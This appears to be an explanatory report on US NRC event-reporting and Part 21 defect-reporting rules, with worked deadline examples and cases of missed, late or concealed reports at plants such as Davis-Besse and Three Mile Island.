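The word "occurrence" in the rule points to a deadline of 10:00, but this criterion covers only conditions that exist "at the time of discovery", so it makes little sense to start the clock before anyone has discovered the condition. The best reading is a deadline of 17:00, counted from when the technician saw a plain equipment failure rather than from the engineer's later review. The engineer reached a conclusion at 15:00, two hours before that deadline, but the licensee must call as soon as practical, so it should call soon after 15:00.

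To defend a call at 23:00, the company would have to show that it needed the evaluation to know whether the event was reportable, that six hours was reasonable given the importance of the system, and that nobody had significant doubts before 15:00. That argument is weak because the technician found a dead controller in a single-train system. It would be much stronger if the technician had only found a reading slightly outside its normal range.

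The LER is due on 30 April, 60 days after 1 March. If the engineer had not looked at the problem until 5 March, the deadline would still be 30 April.

If the reactor had tripped at 02:00 instead, the call would be due by 06:00, and discovering the cause later would not change the deadline.

When a plant's specifications require it to shut down, operators must telephone the NRC within four hours of starting to reduce power. This limit is separate from the deadline for the shutdown itself. In one of the NRC's examples, the specifications give a plant 12 hours from 02:00 to restore a piece of equipment, then six more, until 20:00, to reach hot standby, a shutdown condition in which the plant is still hot. If the operators realise at 11:00 that they can't finish the repair in time and start reducing power then, they must call by 15:00.

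### Reporting while the event continues

After the first call, the licensee must keep the NRC informed for as long as the event lasts. Section 50.72(c) requires these further reports immediately and sets no deadline in hours. They cover worsening conditions, any change in or end to a declared emergency, the results of assessments, whether the response or the measures to protect people are working, and plant behavior "that is not understood".

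The NRC can also ask the licensee to keep a telephone line open continuously.

Suppose the licensee in the example calls at 15:30 about the coolant injection system. At 18:00 another cooling system fails, and the licensee must tell the NRC immediately. If the licensee declares an emergency because of that failure, the one-hour limit for emergencies also starts. If a water level reading then drifts and nobody can explain it, the licensee must report that too, without waiting to find the cause or decide whether the drift matters.

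The duty to report unexplained behavior requires little judgement from the licensee, since operators only have to recognise that they don't understand something. But it applies only during an event that the licensee has already had to report. An unexplained reading on an otherwise normal day doesn't trigger the duty, though the licensee still has to check the reading against the ordinary reporting criteria.

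### A fault repaired before anyone recognised it

Suppose a plant has two trains of emergency cooling. On 1 March, train A is out of service for planned maintenance until 14:00. At 02:00 a relay in train B fails, and nobody notices. At 20:00 a technician replaces the relay as part of a scheduled job and sends the old one to a workshop without realising that it had failed.

On 20 April at 09:00, an engineer reads the workshop's results and compares them with the plant's records. By 15:00 she has worked out that neither train could have cooled the core between 02:00 and 14:00 on 1 March.

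The licensee doesn't have to telephone the NRC under the criterion for safety functions that could have failed, because both trains were working when the engineer discovered the problem. It still has to send a licensee event report (LER) by 19 June, 60 days after the discovery.

If a technician had noticed the relay at 09:00 on 1 March, while both trains were out of service, the licensee would have had to call by 17:00. If the technician had noticed it at 16:00, after train A was back in service, no call would have been due on this ground, but the LER would still have been due.

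The NRC added the words "at the time of discovery" to this criterion in 2000. It considered such past failures significant enough for a written report but saw no need for a telephone call. The same reasoning applies if staff find during a shutdown that a system the plant doesn't currently need could not have worked while the reactor was running.

This makes sense for the plant itself, because nobody at the NRC needs to respond that night to a relay that is no longer installed. But other plants may still be using the same relay, and they could wait up to 60 days for the LER unless the supplier, which has a separate reporting duty under Part 21, discloses the defect sooner. If the engineer had good reason to think the relays now installed in both trains had the same flaw, the condition would still exist and the licensee would have to call within eight hours.

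Only this criterion has the "at the time of discovery" limit. If a diesel generator started on a real loss of power in January and the shift forgot to call, the licensee still has to call when it discovers the omission in March.

### The three-year look-back

A licensee must report a past event if it happened within three years of the date of discovery. This limit applies to non-emergency calls and to LERs, whatever the plant was doing at the time. A condition that began ten years ago counts if it existed at any point in the three years before discovery. If the licensee removed a faulty part four years ago and finds out today that the part would have failed, it generally doesn't have to report the fault under either rule.

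The NRC introduced this three-year limit in 2000 because old events matter less and take a lot of work to investigate. Its example was a procedure that turns out to be unclear, so that the plant may at some point have run in a prohibited condition. If that was likely, the operators' own knowledge or the last three years of records should make it reasonably apparent. The agency didn't think it was worth searching all the older records to rule it out.

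Most commenters wanted a two-year limit, which would cover one refuelling cycle. The NRC chose three years because it calculates its plant performance indicators over that period. Three years includes both a refuelling shutdown and a long stretch of operation, which makes the figures more stable. The NRC expected the extra year to add little burden for companies, since they rarely find events of this kind.

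The three-year limit therefore has more to do with the NRC's statistics and the work of searching records than with how long a fault stays dangerous or informative. Other plants could still learn from a design error that disabled a safety system for years and ended four years ago, but the NRC would have to hear about it another way, such as through a voluntary report.

The age limit doesn't apply if a plant exceeded one of its safety limits, or one of the settings that trigger protective equipment before the plant reaches a safety limit. A separate regulation, 50.36, requires those reports however old the event is.

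## The supplier's duty to report defects

Part 21 requires suppliers to report defects because one supplier may have sold the same faulty part to many plants. People in a factory often can't tell whether a fault endangers a reactor, so the rule gives them weeks to find out, while plant operators have hours to call the regulator about an event.

Section 206 of the 1974 Act requires company officers to notify the NRC of defects "immediately". The NRC's deadlines for carrying out that section allow a firm to wait more than two months before reporting, and that period starts later than an outsider would expect.

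### What counts as a defect

The NRC starts from the basic component. In a power plant, this is any structure, system or part that affects a safety function needed for one of the following:

- keeping the reactor's cooling-water boundary intact
- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down
- preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation doses comparable to the NRC's reference values

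Safety-related services also count as basic components, whoever performs them. A consultancy that makes an arithmetic error in a pipe stress calculation may therefore have supplied a faulty basic component, even if it supplied no hardware.

A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document, the contract that defines what the purchaser will accept. For example, a relay that sticks at 55°C contains a deviation if the contract requires it to work at 60°C, but it may not if the contract never mentions temperature.

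A deviation becomes a defect if the supplier has delivered the component and an evaluation shows that the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC defines that hazard as a loss of safety function large enough to cause a "major reduction" in the protection of the public, but it doesn't quantify "major". The relay that sticks at 55°C may be harmless in a room that never gets above 30°C. If both trains of an emergency cooling system rely on it in a room that heats up during an accident, it clearly creates a substantial safety hazard. A bad batch that the factory scraps before shipping isn't a defect in this sense, however dangerous it would have been.

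The definition of a defect has four more branches. The first is installing, using or operating a component that contains a defect. The second is a hazardous deviation in part of a plant under construction, once the builder has offered that part for acceptance. The third is a hazardous error or omission in a standard reactor design that the NRC has certified or approved. The last is any condition involving a basic component that could contribute to a plant exceeding a safety limit in its technical specifications, even without a deviation. It would cover the relay whose buyer forgot to specify a temperature, but only if the mistake could contribute to exceeding such a limit.

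Suppliers must also report a failure to comply, which means that a plant, an activity or a basic component breaches the Atomic Energy Act or an NRC regulation, order or licence, and the breach relates to a substantial safety hazard. Because compliance is judged against the law, a supplier may have to report even if it has met every term of its contract.

### Ordinary parts in safety systems

Plants also use parts that were not designed for nuclear service, which the NRC calls commercial-grade items. Before one can go into a safety system, it must go through dedication, an acceptance process meant to give reasonable assurance that it will do its safety job as well as an item made under a nuclear quality assurance programme.

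The organisation doing the dedication first identifies the item's critical characteristics, the features of design, material and performance that it must verify. For a relay, these might include the voltage at which it closes and its behaviour when hot. After delivery, the purchaser or a third party checks them by inspection, test or analysis. Where necessary, the purchaser or third party also surveys the manufacturer's quality controls, carries out inspections at the factory or studies the item's past performance. Dedication is complete when the organisation designates the item for use as a basic component. An item can't be dedicated if any of its critical characteristics can't be verified after manufacture. A plant must buy such items from a supplier with a nuclear quality assurance programme.

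Part 21 exempts suppliers "to the extent that they supply commercial grade items". The same factory may therefore have to follow the rule for its nuclear products but not for the relays in its ordinary catalogue. Whoever dedicated those relays for nuclear use must evaluate deviations and report defects, and that can be the manufacturer, a specialist firm or the licensee.

The exemption probably makes it easier for plants to buy from manufacturers for whom nuclear customers are a tiny share of sales. But it also means the firm that knows most about how a part was made may not have to report defects. If a catalogue manufacturer learns that a batch of plastic casings goes brittle after five years, it can tell the NRC but doesn't have to. The dedicating firm has to report the problem, but it may never hear of it and may not have checked for brittleness.

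### Who owes the report

Part 21 applies to NRC licence holders and applicants, companies that build licensed facilities, firms doing business in the United States that supply basic components, and firms with standard reactor designs before the NRC. It covers fuel plants, spent fuel stores and other users of radioactive material as well as power reactors. A firm supplies a component if it is contractually responsible for it, so a distributor that signs the contract may have a duty to report defects in a part that another company made.

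The firm's directors and responsible officers have a personal duty to notify the NRC. They remain responsible even if they authorise somebody else to do it. An engineer who finds a bad weld has no such duty, but the firm must have procedures for reporting the finding to an officer.

The firm must also display the regulation, section 206 and its own procedures in a conspicuous place on its premises. If that isn't practicable, it can post section 206 with a notice naming the person employees may report to. Anyone may also contact the NRC directly. The agency accepts reverse-charge calls and withholds the identity of people who report defects, as far as the law allows.

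### Five deadlines

eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives the current text of the deadlines.

| What the firm must do | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Finish evaluating the deviation or send the NRC an interim report | 60 days | Discovery |
| Tell a director or responsible officer about a defect | 5 working days | The end of the evaluation |
| Notify the NRC by fax or telephone | 2 days | The officer receiving the information |
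| Send the NRC a written report | 30 days | The officer receiving the information |
| Tell purchasers, if the firm can't do the evaluation itself | 5 working days | The firm deciding that it can't |

The firm must finish the evaluation and inform the officer "as soon as practicable", so the deadlines for those two steps are the latest the firm may act. Fax is still the preferred way to give the first notice, and the sender should then call to check that it arrived.

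Under Part 21, the NRC defines "discovery" as completing the document that first identifies a deviation or failure to comply that may be associated with a substantial safety hazard. The 60 days for a licensee event report normally begin when a technician sees the problem, but under Part 21 they begin when that document is complete, and the rule sets no deadline for completing it.

Starting the 60-day evaluation period when the supplier documents a deviation makes some practical sense. A large manufacturer finds minor deviations from specification all the time, and a dated document gives it and any NRC inspector a starting point that both can check. But a slow firm gets more time than a quick one, because a supplier that takes a month to write up a bad test result starts its 60 days a month late. An inspector who objected would have to argue that the firm had not evaluated the deviation as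 soon as practicable, which is much harder to prove than a missed date.

### The longest lawful silence

If the evaluation ends on day 60 and finds a defect, the firm has five working days (normally seven calendar days) to tell an officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. The first notice can therefore lawfully arrive 69 days after discovery, or a little later if a public holiday falls in that period. The written report can arrive on day 97.

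A firm that is still evaluating a deviation on day 60 must send the NRC an interim report by that day, describing the deviation and stating when the evaluation will be finished. The NRC may therefore hear about an unresolved problem nine days earlier than about a defect confirmed on day 60, because the firm with the confirmed defect still has five working days plus two days to report it.

Part 21 sets no fixed outer limit for the formal notice that a problem is a defect, because it has no maximum for the completion date in an interim report. If a firm names a date 180 days after discovery and keeps to it, the formal notice could come on about day 189. The firm must still finish as soon as practicable, so it can't lawfully choose a date to suit itself, but any dispute would be about how long the engineering should take.

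Neither calculation includes the time between the first sighting and the finished document.

### A sticking relay, day by day

Suppose a technician at a relay factory notices on Monday 9 February 2026 that relays from one batch stick when hot. The factory has already shipped others from the same batch to several reactors as basic components. A quality engineer completes the document identifying the deviation on Monday 2 March. The firm has the expertise to judge the hazard itself, and it uses all the time the rule allows. In the first column of dates, the firm finishes the evaluation on day 60. In the second, it needs until the end of July and sends an interim report.

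| Step | Finished on day 60 | Interim report sent |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 March | 2 March |
| Evaluation or interim report due | 1 May: evaluation finds a defect | 1 May: interim report gives 31 July as the end date |
| Evaluation ends | 1 May | 31 July |
| Officer hears by | 8 May | 7 August |
| Fax or call to the NRC by | 10 May (day 69) | 9 August (day 160) |
| Written report by | 7 June (day 97) | 6 September (day 188) |

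In the first case, the NRC learns about the relays 90 days after the technician noticed the problem. In the second, it receives the interim report after 81 days but doesn't learn that the relays are defective for another 100 days. If a technician at a reactor had noticed an equally clear and reportable fault on 9 February, the licensee event report would have been due on 10 April, three weeks before the factory had to send anything.

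The written report must name the person informing the NRC, the part, and the firm that supplied it. It must describe the defect and the hazard, the number and location of these parts that customers have or may receive, and the corrective action, including who is responsible for it and how long it will take. It must also include any advice the firm has given or will give its customers. The firm has to provide this information only "to the extent known".

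The report must also state when the firm obtained the information about the defect, which may be later than the day somebody first saw the relay stick. An NRC reader might therefore learn about 1 May or 8 May but never about 9 February. A licensee event report, by contrast, must date the events themselves.

During this time, Part 21 doesn't require the factory to warn the plants that have the relays. The rule requires a supplier to notify its customers only if it can't do the evaluation itself. A sensible manufacturer would warn them anyway, and a contract might require it to, but under Part 21 a supplier that does its own evaluation can let customers go on using the relays without warning until it has reported to the NRC.

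### When the supplier can't judge the hazard

A supplier often doesn't know how a plant uses its parts. A valve manufacturer may discover that it used the wrong steel without knowing whether a particular valve opens during an accident or drains an unneeded tank. If a supplier determines that it can't decide whether a defect exists, it must inform the purchasers or affected licensees within five working days, and they must evaluate the deviation themselves.

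Customers are best able to answer the question, but passing it to them adds time. Suppose the valve firm takes 30 days to conclude that it can't judge the hazard and tells its customers on day 37. A customer that writes up the deviation that day has the same 69 days to give its own first notice, which is then due 106 days after the supplier's discovery. Each customer also reaches its own conclusion, so one may find a substantial safety hazard while another, with the same valve in a less important place, correctly finds none. A customer that operates a reactor may have to report much sooner, because it must also check the valve against the telephone rule.

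Part 21 sets no separate deadline for a supplier to decide that it can't evaluate a problem itself. The rule also doesn't specify whether a supplier that is still undecided on day 60 can pass the problem on without sending the NRC an interim report, so the cautious course would be to do both.

The handover depends on the supplier knowing where its parts went. The supplier must keep a record of purchasers for ten years after delivery. Reactors run for decades, so a plant may still be using a relay bought 15 years ago from a supplier that has lawfully discarded that record.

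### Contracts, files and inspections

A small machine shop that makes one shaft for a pump may have little other contact with the NRC, so it learns about Part 21 from its customer. Since 6 January 1978, anyone who issues a procurement document for a facility or a basic component has had to state in it, where applicable, that Part 21 applies. The licensee puts the clause in its contract with the pump manufacturer. If the manufacturer orders the shaft as a basic component, it has to put the clause in its own order to the machine shop. If it buys the shaft as a commercial-grade item, that order doesn't need the clause, and the manufacturer or a company further up the supply chain is responsible for dedicating the shaft.

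Firms must keep any notices to purchasers and their evaluations of all deviations for at least five years, including evaluations where they concluded that no report was due. The NRC may inspect the records, the premises and the components. An inspector can therefore check the reasoning behind a decision not to report, which would be impossible if the firm kept only its reports.

In its 1992 *Request for OMB Review*, the NRC justified the paperwork under Part 21 to the White House budget office. It defended keeping records for longer than the office's usual three years, partly because recent reviews had shown that three years was too short to study recurring defects. Keeping lists of purchasers for ten years accounted for 3,200 of the estimated 3,688 hours a year of record-keeping across the industry.

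### Reactor operators report only once

A reactor licensee meets its Part 21 duty by evaluating a defect and reporting it appropriately under 50.72, 50.73 or the equivalent rules for security events. This also satisfies the personal duty of the company's directors and officers under section 206.

According to the 1992 filing, a revision of Part 21 that took effect on 29 October 1991 clarified the evaluation and reporting duties to reduce overlapping reports of the same problem under the NRC's various rules. This seems to cause little delay, since a licensee with a broken safety system may have to call within hours. Section 50.55(e) has a similar arrangement for companies building plants, covering defects found during construction.

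The reports aren't identical, though. A licensee event report identifies the failed component, while a Part 21 report also gives the number and location of similar components at every affected facility, as far as the firm knows them. Sections 50.72 and 50.73 also mostly cover events and conditions at a plant. If a licensee finds a defective relay in a warehouse, no safety system has failed and no limit has been broken, so it is less clear what "appropriate reporting" under the event rules would be, even though relays of the same model may be in service elsewhere.

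The exception for officers who know that the NRC already has the information also reduces duplicate reports. It applies only if someone has notified the agency in writing, so a telephone call from a plant isn't enough. A relay manufacturer also couldn't safely rely on one plant's written report if the report described a single failed relay and the manufacturer knew that the whole batch was bad.

### Penalties

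A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give the required notice faces a civil penalty in the amount set by section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act. Licensees and applicants for licences or design approvals face civil penalties for any failure to notify or otherwise comply with Part 21, whether or not anyone knew of it. The NRC can also take enforcement action against a dedicating firm that fails to evaluate deviations, report defects or keep proper records.

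The section on failure to notify has no matching civil penalty for an ordinary supplier company whose officers never heard about the defect. On its own, that would reward officers for not asking about defects. The requirement to inform an officer within five working days in effect partly closes this gap, because it gives the information to a person who can be fined for not reporting it. But the requirement works only if the firm has completed its document and its evaluation, which a supplier with poor procedures may never do.

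Section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act sets criminal penalties for wilful violations of Part 21's substantive requirements, including the duties to evaluate, to notify, to pass the clause on in contracts and to keep records. The penalties also cover attempts and conspiracies to violate those requirements.

### How many reports the NRC gets

In its 1992 filing, the NRC estimated that about 12,000 licensees and other organisations came under Part 21. It expected them to submit a total of 150 initial notices, 150 written reports and 50 interim reports a year, based partly on the number it had received in the preceding few years. These are old estimates made for a budget office, so they are a rough guide at best. They suggest that the great majority of organisations under the rule reported nothing in a given year, which could mean that serious defects were rare or that many suppliers failed to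 recognise them.

The NRC estimated that a written or interim report would take 95 hours of professional time, and an initial notice two hours. At the assumed rate of $115 an hour, each long report would cost a firm nearly $11,000. NRC staff expected to spend about 12 hours reviewing one. Most of the industry's cost therefore came from investigating defects and writing them up.

For each report, NRC staff ask whether the defect might be a generic problem that affects many plants. The agency had based numerous bulletins, letters and information notices to the industry on Part 21 reports. The staff also entered each report into a database and circulated a monthly internal list showing each report's review status and the reason for closing it. The NRC is therefore the main channel through which a supplier's defect report reaches plants that bought the same part through someone else.

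### The version for newer reactor licences

In March 2026 the NRC amended the notification section of Part 21 to cover Part 53, its newer framework for licensing reactors. Section 53.605 contains a separate version of the duty for companies that hold a Part 53 permit to build a plant or a licence to manufacture reactors. It also applies to holders of a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, until the NRC finds that the plant may start operating. The definitions and the periods of 60 days, five working days, two days and 30 days are the same.

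The NRC's main addition is to require these companies to report a significant breakdown in their quality assurance programme if it could have produced a defect, even if it didn't. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that an unqualified inspector signed off a year's worth of welds. Under the ordinary Part 21 definitions, the firm would have to report this only if it found a bad weld or a hazardous breach of the regulations. Under 53.605, the failed inspection system can be enough to require a report if the breakdown was significant.

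Section 53.605 requires the company to notify, acting through a director, a responsible officer or someone they designate. The first notice can be sent by email. The company must also keep purchase contracts for the lifetime of the facility or component, evaluations for at least ten years and supplier lists of purchasers for 15 years. These retention periods would shorten the time a part could stay in use after the record of its buyer is discarded.

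The NRC's September 2026 proposal, which would change Part 21 as well as the event rules, follows an executive order directing the agency to modernise its regulations, according to Hale. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that the White House office that reviews new regulations received the proposal on 17 July. A separate proposal on licensing very small reactors would also affect Part 21, according to a list of planned NRC rules from HPS (2026). At present, only written interpretations by the NRC's General Counsel, or others the Commission has authorised in writing, bind the agency on what Part 21 means. That provision lapses on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

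## Events and defects that were not reported

The NRC estimated in 1992 that most organisations under Part 21 reported nothing in a typical year, and many of them had nothing to report. But some reports are missing because staff never noticed the fault, or noticed it and decided that the rule didn't cover it. Others arrive late, and occasionally someone hides the problem on purpose. A stricter reporting rule works well against lateness and fairly well against bad decisions about what to report. It helps less with concealment and can do very little about faults that nobody has noticed.

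### Faults that nobody noticed

On 23 July 2020, staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California found a leak in Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater system, the backup water supply for the steam generators. According to NRC's *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*, water had collected under metal-covered insulation and corroded the pipe until it leaked. The reactor was shut down for an unrelated reason, and the system had been running for nearly six days. The leak was on the line to one of the four steam generators. Staff isolated it, and the system kept supplying the other three.

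The corrosion must have started well before July, but the licensee couldn't report damage it hadn't found, just as an AI developer can't report an incident it hasn't found. A shorter deadline wouldn't have revealed the damage sooner, because somebody would still have had to take off the insulation or test the pipe. Event reports help only afterwards, by explaining how staff discovered the fault so that other plants know where to look.

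### The warning that Babcock and Wilcox didn't pass on

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let water escape from the reactor's cooling system. An instrument made the system look full, so the operators cut off emergency cooling that had started automatically. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, so they closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent power, and the core was unharmed.

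Babcock and Wilcox had designed both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island. Two of its engineers, Joseph Kelly in November 1977 and Bert Dunn in February 1978, wrote internal memos urging the company to tell its customers not to shut off emergency cooling too soon. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island later found that another department had questions about the advice, nobody resolved them, and the company still hadn't sent out new instructions by 28 March 1979. That morning a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back emergency cooling, and water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. In 1980 the NRC proposed a civil penalty against Babcock and Wilcox for failing to report what its engineers had known.

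The warning got stuck between departments, and nobody at the company seems to have decided that it was too minor to report. Part 21 now addresses such delays by requiring an evaluation or an interim report within 60 days of discovery. If Dunn's memo had counted as discovery, that deadline would have fallen in April 1978, nearly a year before the accident.

The company might have replied that the memo was about operators' instructions and that no part had failed to meet its contract's requirements, so there was no deviation to evaluate. The NRC's stronger argument would have been that the definition of a defect also covers conditions that could contribute to a plant exceeding a safety limit.

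The NRC also knew about the Davis-Besse event but didn't warn the operators of similar reactors. A report about the valve wasn't enough, because someone also had to recognise that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake.

### Defects that licensees thought they didn't have to report

In mid-2009, NRC inspectors at one plant found defects that the licensee might have failed to report, and agency staff then began checking LERs for other cases. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) examined whether reactor operators were reporting defects as section 206 of the 1974 Act requires. The office is part of the NRC but audits and investigates the agency independently.

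NRC staff had found 24 LERs from December 2009 to September 2010 that described apparent defects the licensees hadn't reported under Part 21. The auditors searched LERs from June 2009 to June 2010 and found 11. They asked NRC staff to check these, and the staff agreed on five. For the other six, the staff either disagreed or couldn't tell from the reports.

These counts are probably too low, because both searches used LERs and so could find a defect only if it had contributed to an event serious enough to require one. A manufacturing defect that disables one of a plant's two emergency cooling pumps may never lead to an LER if the licensee repairs the pump in time, but another plant may have pumps with the same defect in both trains.

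The auditors also read the control room logs of three reactors for the last quarter of 2009. They concluded that for every safety-related equipment failure a plant reported, several others fell below the threshold for event reports. Not all of those failures came from defects.

Four of the seven senior resident inspectors the auditors interviewed said that if a faulty component hadn't caused a reportable event, the licensee did no separate evaluation under Part 21. Some industry representatives described this as their standard practice. The auditors calculated that it applied to licensees with at least 28 per cent of the reactor fleet, or about 29 of the 104 reactors then operating. Part 21 reports from nuclear plants had also dropped sharply after 2001.

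The licensees had reasons for reading the rule this way. Part 21 lets them meet their duty through the event rules, and the NRC's official explanation of the 1991 revision went further, stating that if an event wasn't reportable under 50.72 or 50.73, evaluating it was enough to meet the obligations of Part 21. The 2000 edition of NUREG-1022, the guidance on event reports, then said that a defect at an operating reactor might need a separate Part 21 report only if it was in an uninstalled spare part. The Inspector General's office found that this contradicted section 206, which requires reports of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard even if they haven't caused an event.

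The audit slightly exaggerates the difference between the two sets of rules by describing the event rules as covering only actual losses of safety function. Those rules also cover conditions that could have prevented a safety function from being performed, but their exception for redundant equipment still leaves out many defects.

NRC inspectors were also confused. One thought that evaluating an event under the event rules met a licensee's Part 21 duty, and another thought that Part 21 was more the supplier's responsibility. A 1977 collection of questions and answers was still valid, but newer staff seldom used it. Regional staff asked NRC managers for clarification and learned only that people interpreted the rule in several ways. One possible violation had remained unresolved for two years.

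The NRC also had a procedure for inspecting defect reporting, but nothing in its routine inspection programme prompted inspectors to use it. The agency had not fined a plant licensee or taken any other significant enforcement action over Part 21 reporting for at least eight years. Licensees therefore risked little by adopting the reading that required fewer reports.

The Inspector General's office made five recommendations, including revising Part 21, correcting NUREG-1022 and adding the inspection procedure to the routine programme. NRC managers said the audit would help make the rules clearer. Some of the recommendations were still open six years later, when NRC staff reported on them in *Status of Recommendations* (2017).

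### Counterfeit parts that plants didn't have to track

A plant can also have a defective part that no one is required to count. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022) examined complaints about such items, which include parts with false markings or test certificates. According to the complaints, most if not all US plants had these parts, and the NRC had lowered its standards for overseeing them and hadn't dealt with earlier allegations. Auditors reviewed the NRC's oversight at the same time.

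The NRC's Office of the Inspector General confirmed that operating plants contained counterfeit parts but couldn't establish how many. According to its *NRC OIG Releases Two Reports on Findings*, this was because the NRC requires licensees to track these parts only if the problem reaches a set level of seriousness. The claim that "most, if not all" plants contain them is therefore hard to prove or disprove.

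It also makes patterns across plants hard to see. Six fake circuit breakers at six plants would suggest a dishonest supplier, but each one may look like a minor purchasing problem to the plant that finds it. If each licensee records only the serious cases, nobody may connect them. A lower reporting threshold would help, but the NRC would receive many reports about parts that don't matter for safety. It would be less burdensome for plants to keep a simple record of every suspect part and report only the serious ones. Nine days after the inquiry, the head of the NRC's staff ordered several actions in response, according to NRC's *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry*.

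### Late reports and the penalties for them

The Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning, and the NRC's regional office learned of it nearly four hours later. The NRC created its one-hour reporting deadline only after the accident, so the licensee did not violate it.

Lateness is the easiest failure for a reporting rule to fix. If a reactor trips at 02:00 and the licensee calls the NRC at 09:00, the plant's records and the NRC's recording of the call show that the licensee missed the four-hour deadline. A supplier's lateness is harder to prove because the supplier largely controls when its 60 days begin.

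Under the NRC's enforcement plan of 2000, a late call is a lesser violation unless it substantially affected the agency's response. According to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper for the commissioners, the agency usually tells the licensee about a "minor" or "non-cited" violation and expects it to fix the problem. The NRC can take stronger action, even over a minor violation, if the licensee doesn't correct it or broke the rule wilfully. When the NRC considers a fine, it can also take into account whether the licensee found the violation itself and how quickly the licensee corrected it.

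A licensee that finds in its own logs that it missed a required call therefore does better to report it immediately. If an inspector finds the omission later, an ordinary mistake may look deliberate. But this incentive depends on a reasonable chance of discovery. It also works best when the licensee accepts that the event was reportable, which many licensees in the 2011 audit did not.

Fines haven't always stopped repeat violations. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reviewed the industry's record and found that some operators had paid repeated fines for similar violations. One of them, Commonwealth Edison, which ran a dozen reactors, had paid nearly $1.5 million for 23 violations at five plants, or about $65,000 per violation.

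### Problems that someone concealed

Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, is also the best-known case of concealment. *Nuclear Inspections*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, describes photographs from a refuelling shutdown in the spring of 2000 that showed streams of rust running down the lid of the reactor vessel. The licensee wrongly assumed that water had dripped onto the lid from above and restarted the reactor. In 2002 workers found that leaking cooling water, which contained boric acid, had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid. The NRC fined the licensee more than $5 million for several violations, including its handling of the inspections in 2000.

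Between those two shutdowns, the NRC had asked directly about the part that was failing and whether the plant was safe to keep running past the end of 2001. In a 2006 deferred prosecution agreement, the licensee accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC during that discussion, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

A reporting deadline doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, but Part 21's personal and criminal penalties make lying riskier, and the evaluations that firms must keep give investigators records to examine. The NRC's Office of Investigations handles such cases. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #39*, the office's investigators are trained to tell honest mistakes from dishonest acts.

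### How the NRC learns of missing reports

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor site, where they can compare what they see each day with what the licensee reports. The staff paper found that inspectors are more likely to spot significant problems during this daily work and when they follow up selected issues than during the large team inspections that had taken place every two years. Over ten years, the NRC recorded 972 findings under its procedure for checking how licensees identify and fix their own problems. Twelve were "white", the second-lowest of four grades of seriousness, and none of these came from a team inspection.

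Logs let inspectors and auditors review events that nobody told them about. The 2011 audit used them to find equipment failures below the reporting threshold, and an inspector can use them to check when a shift crew first recorded a problem. But the logs will be missing any failure that a technician didn't recognise.

Automatic records are harder to leave incomplete. When a reactor trips, plant computers record it and the plant stops supplying electricity, so a licensee could hardly keep it secret. A failure in idle standby equipment leaves much less evidence.

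Employees may know about problems that were never recorded. The Los Angeles Times found that some violations had come to light only through confidential tips or because an NRC inspector happened to appear, and that nobody knew how many others had gone undetected. Complaints also led to the 2022 inquiry into counterfeit parts. Part 21's workplace notices therefore have a practical use, although workers still have to trust that they won't lose their jobs for reporting problems.

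### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

A plant with no recorded violations may be well run, or its inspectors may be missing violations. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate these explanations with data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. His statistical models estimated how often plants broke the rules, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and violations that persisted from one inspection to the next.

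In a simplified model, a plant commits an average of λ violations between inspections, and an inspector notices each one with probability *p*. The inspector then records an average of *p* × λ violations. An average of three recorded violations could mean that the plant commits an average of three and the inspector finds them all, or that it commits an average of six and the inspector finds half. Records from one inspector at one plant aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

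A simple comparison of inspectors estimates their relative detection rates much better than it estimates the total number of violations. If inspector A records an average of four violations per inspection at a group of plants and inspector B records two at very similar plants, B's detection rate is probably about half of A's. Estimating the total requires further assumptions, because there are four violations per inspection if A notices everything but eight if A misses half.

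Feinstein used his models to study which factors made violations more likely, rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, and measure how much detection rates varied among inspectors. He also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, a category of particularly significant safety events. This question matters most for a reporting rule, because a missed paperwork error is much less serious than a missed fault that later leads to an accident.

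The comparison between inspectors works only if their assignments don't depend on how safe the plants are. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC assigns less experienced resident inspectors to more distant plants, which reduces emergency training for the plants' employees. So a distant plant may have both weaker safety practices and an inspector who notices less, which could make it look safer than it is.

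More recent NRC figures also suggest that the number of findings depends partly on the inspectors. Lowest-grade findings that came to light because something went wrong at a plant fell by roughly 25 to 50 per cent over 20 years. Findings that NRC inspectors identified themselves fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again from 2021 to 2024. NRC staff attribute these swings partly to how inspectors interpreted the threshold for recording a finding and partly to the pandemic, which disrupted inspections. In 2013 GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the NRC investigate why its regional offices differed in the findings they recorded. The NRC then gave inspectors new guidance and training, and the regions became more consistent.

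### Fewer inspections from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the agency's routine inspections since the present system began in 2000. The staff had compared the average annual inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site with the hours they proposed.

| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
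| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-solving and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
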